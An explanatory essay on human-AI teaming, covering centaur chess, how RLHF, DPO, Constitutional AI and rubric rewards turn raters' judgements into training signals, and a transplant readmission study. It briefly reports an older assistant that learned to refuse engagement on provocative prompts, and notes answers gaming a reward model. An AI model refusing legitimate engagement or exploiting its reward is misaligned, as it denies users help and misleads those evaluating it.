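# Human-AI Teaming and Human Feedback: Where People's Judgement Enters the Performance of AI Systems

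## What the centaur idea is and where people's judgement enters an AI system

In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems work on the same task. A *centaur* is one form of this, a combination of a person and a machine that produces one joint result. The word comes from chess, where some events since the late 1990s have let players consult a chess program, or *engine*, during the game. Some authors, including Saghafian and Idan, now also use the word for AI models trained on people's judgements. Chess is a good place to begin because a game ends in a score, so one can ask fairly precisely what the person added.

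### Advanced and freestyle chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million moves a second. People and chess engines had complementary strengths, so Kasparov proposed that they play as partners, in a format he called advanced chess. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first trial, a 1998 match in León, Spain, between Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC running the engine of his choice. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with engines on both sides they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

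In eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, an entrant could be a person, an engine, or any mixture of the two. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had two machines in the first tournament, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, which is club strength; some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. Using three computers, they won the final 2.5–1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had engines and the help of a strong colleague.

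Kasparov generalized from this, writing that "weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine but a worse process.

The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the engines' consensus. Each worked through some of the lines. When one found a strong move, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of their two main engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular types of position. At move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. They played a queen move instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could push his centre pawns.

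This fits Kasparov's claim but is weak evidence for a general rule. The final consisted of one win and three draws. The win came from an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the engine server, with a key move he had found months earlier in someone's correspondence game. A rating reflects how well a player does alone at the board, and "weak human" understates the ability of someone who knows one opening that well.

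In a larger comparison, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch studied data from 3,281 chess competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2025) reports that they found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs. So Kasparov seems to have been right that playing strength does not make someone a good centaur. Krakowski and colleagues could only suggest what might, such as skill at data analysis or at configuring the engine.

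Shoresh and Loewenstein also write that a centaur consistently took first place in the freestyle events, although engines by then played better than any person. But in June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first of 112 entrants in the stage that selected the ten finalists of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

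### Whether people still add anything at chess

Whether a centaur performs better depends on what it is compared with. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A beginner who copies an engine's moves can beat a grandmaster who has no engine. This is augmentation, because the beginner plays far better than they would alone, but it is not synergy, because the engine would have won without the beginner. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) argues that, in chess research generally, finding that people play better with AI does not by itself establish synergy.

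Synergy has become hard to find as engines have improved. In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. The richest recent evidence comes from correspondence chess. Players have days to consider each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards won the federation's 32nd world championship in 2022. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that not long before, he could still win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, the engines recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a dead draw. He found a rook move that led to a won endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Engines then began evaluating positions with neural networks. In one game of the championship final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to induce a single pawn advance, and the game was still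 drawn. He thinks such slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

Edwards took the title with two wins, one after an opponent's clerical error and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from those, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in 120 games. For the next final, which ended in August 2025, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten resulting from the sudden death of the former champion Dronov. Ten people shared the title.

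These finals show that the best players, with days to think, no longer add enough to beat another person who has similar engines. No engine competes alone, so the results cannot show whether the person adds nothing. The lack of wins may be partly due to the game itself. If correct play leads to a draw and engines already play almost correctly, good advice cannot turn that draw into a win.

Shoresh and Loewenstein approached the question by simulation. No people took part. For the human they substituted Maia, a neural network trained only on people's games and set to a rating of 1900, a strong amateur level. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned only by playing against itself. When both chose the same move, the team played it. When they differed, a "manager" picked one of the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, starting from 500 opening positions with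 each colour. The score is wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games, and the team has synergy if

expected score (team) > max [expected score (Maia), expected score (Leela)].

In the first round Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and the opponent was a weak setting of Stockfish.

| Who chose between the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody: Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Nobody: Leela alone | 0.3515 |
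| A second Stockfish, searching one move deep | 0.4775 |
| The same Stockfish at its best deeper setting | 0.501 |
| A network trained on game results to pick the player | 0.5435 |
| An "oracle" that simulated both moves against the actual opponent | 0.799 |

Every manager in the table produced synergy, whereas choosing at random gave a score between those of the two players. The trained network did best of the realistic managers even though it saw only the board and never the two proposed moves. It had learned which player to choose in which positions. The Stockfish manager was far stronger at chess, but it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would play it. At its deepest setting, however, the same Stockfish would have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves, far above the team's score.

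Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela, raising the opponent's strength each time. The Stockfish manager and the trained network both still improved on Leela alone at the first step up, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still made large gains, and it chose Maia's moves only rarely, which suggests that a few of the weaker player's moves were valuable and that the other managers could not identify them. I don't read the oracle's score as a measure of human insight, because almost any second opinion would help a manager with that much foresight.

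### Pretrained models, further training and raters

The human contribution in that experiment came from people's past choices, stored in Maia's network, and no person chose a move. Chatbots store human judgement in a similar way.

A *pretrained model* is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained on people's judgements of its answers. Its developers run a very large collection of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. People wrote most of that text, so the model already contains a good deal of human knowledge and opinion, though the writers were not judging its answers. Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text.

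Further training adjusts the same parameters using material that bears more directly on how to answer. Much of this material comes from *raters*, people paid or asked to write, compare or score answers. Vats, Nizam and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Human-AI Teaming with Large Pre-Trained Models* that OpenAI's InstructGPT led researchers to see the value of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that raters are likely to prefer. Some further training needs no rater, for example when a program checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests.

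### Following one question through the system

Suppose that on Thursday someone asks a chatbot whether the rice she cooked on Sunday is still safe to eat.

Long before she asks, the developer's staff write instructions for the model, perhaps that answers about food should state the risk plainly without lecturing. Raters also write example answers to questions like hers. A rater who keeps leftovers all week will write different examples from one who throws rice out the next morning, and the model learns from both.

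Raters also compare answers, such as two replies to a question about leftovers, one a flat yes and the other a yes that depends on how soon the rice went into the fridge. The rater picks the better one, and training on many such choices makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Vats and colleagues describe active learning, which limits this work by sending people only the cases where the model's confidence falls below a threshold.

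Once a model is finished, evaluators assess how good it is. They give it test questions and grade the answers, or vote between the answers of two models. These grades and votes do not change the model by themselves. They affect users through what the developer does next, which may be to release the model, hold it back or train it again.

When she then uses it, she knows that the pan stood on the stove until Monday morning, which no rater could have known. She can include that in her question, or she can throw the rice away despite a reassuring answer.

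Finally, someone may check the answer with AI help. A second model might flag that the answer left out cooling time, and a person then decides whether the objection is sound. An answer about rice doesn't need this, but a person may be unable to check a long legal memo or a large piece of software unaided. The checker can be a rater, an evaluator or the user, so this kind of judgement can also enter at any of the earlier points.

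The woman with the rice is present while the model produces her answer, but the raters are absent, and most of them will never see any of her questions. Vats and colleagues count both kinds of involvement as human-AI teaming, and their survey contains an example of each. They drafted the manuscript, asked ChatGPT-4 for comments on the language and the placement of citations, and revised it where they saw fit. They could reject any suggestion because they had the draft in front of them. The raters who had helped shape ChatGPT-4 also influenced those suggestions, but only through general tendencies they had trained into the model, and they could not object when a tendency suited this manuscript badly.

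The difference also affects what researchers can measure. When the person is present, they can test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together to look for augmentation or synergy. Researchers cannot remove a rater's past judgement from the model when it answers, so the nearest equivalent is to compare the model before and after the training that used that judgement.

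## How people's judgements become a training signal

A rater who picks the better of two answers about leftovers judges only those two answers, but the chatbot writes a new one when someone else asks about leftover rice. To apply raters' judgements to new answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer raters will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Human feedback* means everything people contribute to this process, including example answers, comparisons, scores and comments.

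### The first experiments

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For many other tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward, but people can recognise a good attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program trained on the network's predictions. For one task, the researchers made the comparisons themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

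Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. Because the network rated the rest, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. But they had to keep making comparisons as the program changed. Christiano and colleagues ran a test in which a second program made the comparisons instead of people, and only at the start of training. A Pong player trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies never ended.

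Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models at OpenAI. Their models summarised posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and their dataset contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries. In 61% of cases, raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to those written by the posts' authors. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce weak summaries as well as good ones, whereas comparisons indicate which summaries are better. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, which explained part of the gain. Controlling for length lowered the preference for them by about 5%.

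The researchers also chose to use their own idea of a good summary as the standard, and hired raters because they could not make so many comparisons themselves. In an earlier project, raters had approved summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often the raters agreed with them. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

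### The guidelines and the raters

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the procedure from summaries to almost any written request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains how the company made InstructGPT from GPT-3, a pretrained model whose largest version had 175 billion parameters.

The researchers made the first decisions when they wrote the guidelines for raters. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even then, a rater could favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine, law or a loan application. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would rather get from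 a customer assistant.

Instructions to raters can affect how a model answers. During InstructGPT's training, researchers told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that their instruction had caused such hedging.

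About 40 contractors did the rating. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance platform, and Scale AI, a data company, and screened them first. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, for which the researchers wanted an average grade of about 6 out of 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The screening therefore favoured people who judged much as the researchers did. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

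### Demonstrations and comparisons

Raters did two kinds of work, on prompts that came partly from them and partly from OpenAI's customers. (A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to answer.)

| Stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | What raters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked several answers |
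| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In a demonstration, the rater writes the whole answer to a prompt. The pretrained model then learns to predict these answers, just as it learned to predict web pages. Raters also had to write most of the prompts at this stage because customers seldom sent the original GPT-3 plain instructions.

For a comparison, the rater ranked between four and nine answers to one prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The rater had less freedom here, because the model had already written the answers and even the best might still be bad. The rater also had to guess what the customer wanted. Customers influenced the outcome through what they asked for, and they were an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees.

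Any two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Raters in a second group, whom OpenAI hired without screening and whose judgements it kept out of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. If raters split in the same proportion on every comparison, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, since two raters agree when both side with the majority or both with the minority (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The training data do not show these splits directly because the researchers usually had only one rater judge each comparison to save money.

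### The reward model

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. This number, r, is the reward for an answer. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

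If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues compare to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives one player's chance of beating the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities, so the researchers were free to set the average reward for the raters' own demonstrations at zero.

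The reward model starts with poor predictions and improves by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong it was:

loss = −average of log P(the answer the rater chose is preferred)

If the reward model gives A a 69% chance of being picked, the loss is 0.37 when the rater picks A and 1.17 when the rater picks B. If 69 out of 100 raters pick A, a prediction of 69% gives the lowest average loss. When only one rater judges each pair, the reward model has to infer such proportions from similar pairs on which raters chose differently.

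To test how well a reward model predicts the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained the model on four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. The model was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices it had trained on. This was nearly as accurate as using one rater's choice to predict another's.

From this point on, the reward model replaces the raters and scores answers that none of them has read. Any bias in the raters' choices carries over into those scores.

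### Optimisation and the penalty for drifting

In the last stage, the model that had learned from demonstrations received customers' prompts and wrote answers, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The InstructGPT models wrote 256,000 answers in this way. The researchers subtracted a penalty from each reward:

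score = r(y) − beta × log [ p(y) / start(y) ]

Here y is an answer, p(y) is the probability that the model in training now gives it, and start(y) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times beta. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model learned from, since an answer unlike those can get a high score without being good.

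The larger the beta the developer chooses, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it follows the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. They also found that this stage made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and recovered much of the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining text.

For any reward and any beta, one can calculate what the highest-scoring model would look like. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the result, which earlier researchers had also derived:

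best(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. To see why this model is the best one, rearrange the formula to express the reward as beta × log [ best(y) / start(y) ] + beta × log Z, and put that into the score. The starting probabilities cancel, and the average score of any model p becomes

beta × log Z − beta × (sum over all answers of p(y) × log [ p(y) / best(y) ])

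The first term is the same for every model. The sum in the second term measures how far p is from the best model. This sum is never negative and is zero only when p is the best model, so every other model scores lower.

### How a modest majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose 69% of raters prefer a conditional yes about the rice (A) to a flat yes (B). A reward model that has learned this gives A a reward 0.8 higher than B's, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69. In the best model, the odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.8 / beta). The table shows how often that model gives A, counting only these two answers.

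| Beta | Odds of A multiplied by | A, if the starting model gave both equally often | A, if the starting model gave it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 83% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 2,981 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and beta is 1, the trained model gives A exactly as often as raters prefer it. With a beta of 0.1, it almost never gives the other answer, even though nearly a third of raters preferred it. The starting model's odds matter a good deal when beta is high but hardly at all when it is low. The raters therefore determine which answer is preferred and by how much, while the developer sets how strongly the model favours that answer by choosing beta.

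At InstructGPT's beta of 0.02, the formula would multiply the odds by more than 10¹⁷. The formula gives the limit towards which training pushes the model. No real model reaches this limit, because training stops long before the optimum and training on pretraining text moves the model in another direction.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the 31% chose B. If they misread the question, near-certainty is an improvement, for the same reason that a majority vote is usually more reliable than one voter. But if they understood the risk and still wanted a short answer, the model has dropped a reasonable preference, and users who share it will rarely see the answer they would have liked. The reward gap is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Ouyang and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the judgements of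 raters from that group might deserve more weight.

### What the training changed in InstructGPT

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Including a few examples of instructions and good answers in the prompt improved GPT-3's answers, but raters still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time. Training on demonstrations alone produced part of the improvement, and training on people's comparisons of answers added more.

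The gain took little computation. Training the largest model on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

The second group of raters, who had contributed nothing to the training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This is evidence that the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it, although both groups came from the same two suppliers. Some other measurements depend less on taste. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

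The models whose answers people preferred were not always more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3. But the smallest, whose answers raters had preferred to those of the largest GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size. InstructGPT showed no less social bias than GPT-3, and it produced less toxic text only when the prompt asked it to be respectful.

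### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the raters and removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the best model, which ties each answer's reward to its probability. If one knows the probabilities before and after training, one can work backwards to the reward, except for the unknown Z. But Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it disappears from the gap between them:

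rA − rB = beta × log [ best(A) / start(A) ] − beta × log [ best(B) / start(B) ]

Developers can put this gap into the reward model's loss and train the language model directly on that loss. For each pair, training raises the probability of the answer the rater chose and lowers that of the other. The adjustment is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. This method doesn't use a reward model to score new answers or any reinforcement learning.

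Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimization on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and was as good or better at summarising and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable in training.

People do at least as large a share of the judging in direct preference optimization (DPO) as in InstructGPT's method. In the basic version of DPO, a person compared every pair the model learns from, whereas in InstructGPT's last stage a reward model scored new answers. A majority preference has the same mathematical effect in both methods. If 69% of raters prefer A to B and beta is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of producing A over B are 2,981 times those of the starting model. Developers often reuse public collections of comparisons,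 and so adopt the guidelines that someone else wrote for those raters.

### AI feedback under written principles

Another variant replaces some of the raters with a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human judgements of which answers were harmful. Researchers wrote 16 principles, including one to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

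The training had two stages. First, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers had it criticise each reply under a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it, several times. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, that model produced pairs of answers. Another model received each pair with one of the principles and gave the probability that each answer was the better one. These probabilities replaced raters' choices in training the reward model. The rest followed the usual RLHF procedure.

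People still made about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. It learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Raters' earlier choices had also shaped the helpful assistant that wrote the first replies. For harmlessness, though, people supplied only 16 principles and a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they think a wider group of people should develop such principles in future.

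When the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost completely certain of its choices, and the assistant trained on its judgements gave more extreme answers. Limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better results. By the preference formula, a 60% preference means a reward gap of only about 0.4. At a beta of 0.1, even that gap would lead the best model to give the favoured answer 98% of the time, if both answers were equally likely before training. Too much training could also lead the assistant to put stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", into most of its replies to provocative prompts.

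In the final tests, raters found the new assistant, trained with AI feedback, more harmless than an older one trained on human judgements of harm. The raters who supplied the older harmlessness data had tended to reward refusals to engage, and the older assistant had learned to give them. For the final tests, Anthropic told raters to prefer an answer that explained its objections when both answers were equally harmless. The older assistant was therefore judged by a standard that its training data had worked against. Some of the apparent advantage of AI feedback over human feedback may come from better instructions, which human raters could also have followed.

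### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks the judgement of an answer into separate criteria. For the question about rice, a food safety expert might write three: the answer warns against rice that stood out overnight (3 points), asks how soon it went into the fridge (2 points), and is short (1 point). A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum:

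reward = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + wK × sK

Each s is the judge's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The expert decides in advance what makes an answer good and how much each criterion counts, but never sees the model's answers. The AI judge evaluates those. An automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works, is more reliable than an AI judge, but many questions have no such check.

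In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated the criteria before training began, and the same criteria could be used to judge as many answers as the developer wanted to generate. There were 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each, or about 3,000 in total. Four fifths of the prompts were used for training. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged a small Qwen model's answers over 50 training steps, for about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth.

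*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on such checklists clearly outperformed training on a judge's single overall rating, and did at least as well as training with a judge that had a reference answer for comparison. Breaking the question into criteria seems to help the judge, though these results depend on AI judges applying the criteria correctly.

Fixed points can also give the same score to answers that people would not value equally. Under the rice rubric, an answer that only gives the warning earns 3 points, and so does a short answer that only asks about the fridge, although most people would want the warning. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out this kind of tie, and also that a criterion's points don't reflect how well it distinguishes between the answers the model is currently producing. They keep the experts'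 criteria but replace the fixed points with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates an answer's overall quality from the pattern of criteria it meets. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the method scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four sets of test questions than a standard reinforcement learning method.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* also covers rubrics that models, rather than experts, generate for each prompt from general principles. People then decide only the principles, so this arrangement is much like Anthropic's.

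### What laboratories used in 2026

Anthropic was using both human comparisons and AI feedback in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that the company hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It also says that, after pretraining, the model was trained towards the values in Claude's constitution, which grew out of the 2022 method. *Claude’s new constitution* says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies to mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

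OpenAI's descriptions are less specific. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.6 system card that the training data include material from users and from "human trainers and researchers", and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, OpenAI attributes better behaviour partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". "Grading" could mean scoring with a reward model trained on raters' choices, a rubric or an automatic check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists synthetic data and human-generated text among more than 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Human-generated text includes ordinary web pages, so the entry is not evidence that raters contributed.

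The evidence for DPO and expert-written rubrics comes from research papers, whose experiments mostly used small models. These papers show that the methods can work, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI uses them to train its leading models. The companies' statements indicate that people still compare answers at Anthropic and still supply training material at OpenAI, but give no figures for the number of raters or comparisons, or for how much people contribute relative to AI feedback and synthetic data.

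## Whether a model trained on human feedback is itself a centaur

After training, raters' choices remain only as changes in a model's parameters. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, argue that such a model can still be a centaur. They compare people and algorithms to two companies, which can form a partnership and stay separate, or can merge. Consulting a chatbot is like a partnership, whereas RLHF is closer to a merger. Saghafian and Idan also think that language models owe much of their success to having become centaurs. This causal claim could be false even if their definition of a centaur is sensible.

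### Saghafian and Idan's definition

A centaur has to meet three conditions. It learns from at least one set of data that records human intuition, such as people's preferences, opinions or decisions. Those data directly change the model's parameters. And the developer limits their influence, because intuition can mislead. Saghafian and Idan call this *symbiotic learning* and describe it with three sets of parameters:

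θM = the parameters with the lowest average loss on ordinary data

θH = the parameters with the lowest average loss on human judgements

θS = the parameters γ with the lowest combined loss, given θM and θH, subject to C(γ, θM) ≤ c1 and C(γ, θH) ≤ c2

The first model learns from data about the task, the second learns to predict people's judgements, and the third combines the first two. C is any restriction the developer imposes, and c1 and c2 set how tight it is. Some methods leave a part out, such as training on demonstrations, which needs no separate model of human judgement.

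RLHF fits this scheme well. The pretrained model supplies θM, the reward model is θH, and γ is the parameters of the finished chatbot. The restriction is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation also meets the three conditions.

Saghafian and Idan hope that a well-chosen restriction will let a model follow people's intuition where it helps and filter out their biases. The penalty in RLHF can't separate the two, because it depends only on how much more likely an answer has become. It restrains the model equally whether raters favoured a correct answer or a mistake.

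### The difference from other human-in-the-loop methods

People contribute to many AI systems that Saghafian and Idan would not call centaurs. In active learning, for example, people label selected cases, but they object that this treats the person as an oracle. A radiologist who labels a scan is supposed to report a fact, and any other competent radiologist should give the same label. By contrast, a rater who prefers one answer about leftovers to another contributes her own judgement.

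Other methods use people's judgements, but not to train the model. A hospital may send difficult cases to a doctor and leave the rest to software, or a developer may ask people to grade a finished model.

In practice, RLHF also uses raters partly as oracles. OpenAI screened out people who disagreed with its researchers, which it would have had less reason to do if raters' personal judgement were what mattered.

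The word "intuition" causes a similar difficulty. Saghafian and Idan, following Herbert Simon and Daniel Kahneman, describe it as unconscious pattern recognition. They therefore doubt that a model trained only on people's written reasoning is a full centaur, because such reasoning is conscious and explicit. But a rater who checks an answer against a guideline also reasons consciously, and the recorded choice looks the same whether the rater used reasoning or intuition.

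They also cite psychologists who trust intuition only when it comes from long experience in a stable setting with reliable feedback. They argue that RLHF keeps the setting stable because the penalty prevents the model from changing too fast. But this stability does little to improve the rater's own experience, since a rater who picks an answer about leftover rice never finds out whether anybody fell ill.

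Under this definition, the two amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament and their computers would not count as a centaur, even though the word comes from teams like theirs. The amateurs never changed the parameters of their engines.

| | Do people contribute their own judgement? | Does it change the model's parameters? | Is a person there when the answer is produced? |
|---|---|---|---|
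| Freestyle chess team | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone prompting a chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Active learning | No, they supply correct labels | Yes | Not necessarily |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |

Of these four, only RLHF meets Saghafian and Idan's conditions. They do say that their definitions are not black-and-white and may change.

### The transplant study at the Mayo Clinic

Their main evidence that a centaur can beat both people and algorithms comes from a study of transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. They had the records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants, and 23% of the patients had been readmitted.

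The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

They trained several algorithms on three quarters of the patients and tested them on the rest. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best.

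Thirty-eight clinicians, with an average of 17 years' experience, each reviewed up to five of the test patients, using the same information the algorithm had. They estimated each patient's risk, then saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their estimate. This produced 125 evaluations of 83 patients.

| Who made the prediction | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | Survey | 55.0% |
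| Clinicians who had seen the algorithm's prediction | Survey | 61.2% |
| Algorithm alone | Survey | 88.6% |
| Algorithm alone | Whole test set | 84.0% |
| Algorithm with a model of the clinicians' judgement | Whole test set | 86.4% |

The second row is the kind of teamwork familiar from chess, in which a person looks at the case and hears the machine's advice. It shows augmentation but no synergy, because the clinicians would have done much better by copying the algorithm. On average, they moved their estimates only about 36% of the way toward the algorithm's. The transplant specialists moved theirs 54%, and their AUC rose from 64.8% to 87.7%.

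The last row is what Orfanoudaki and colleagues call the centaur. They could not ask clinicians about all 1,537 patients, so they fitted a linear formula to the survey estimates. The formula is a weighted sum of factors such as age, body mass index and average blood glucose, and its results differed from the clinicians' estimates by about 11 percentage points on average. They calculated it for every patient, added the result to XGBoost's inputs and retrained the algorithm. The AUC rose by 2.4 points.

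It is not entirely clear why this helped. The formula used only measurements that the algorithm already had, so it added no new facts about any patient. A later version of *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, by Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, attributes the gain to differences in how clinicians and the algorithm judged patients. Clinicians relied on average glucose and a history of diabetes, whereas the algorithm relied more on how much glucose varied during the stay. The formula's predictions and the algorithm's were almost uncorrelated. On its own the formula had an AUC of only 57.1%, but it may have been right about some patients whom the algorithm misjudged.

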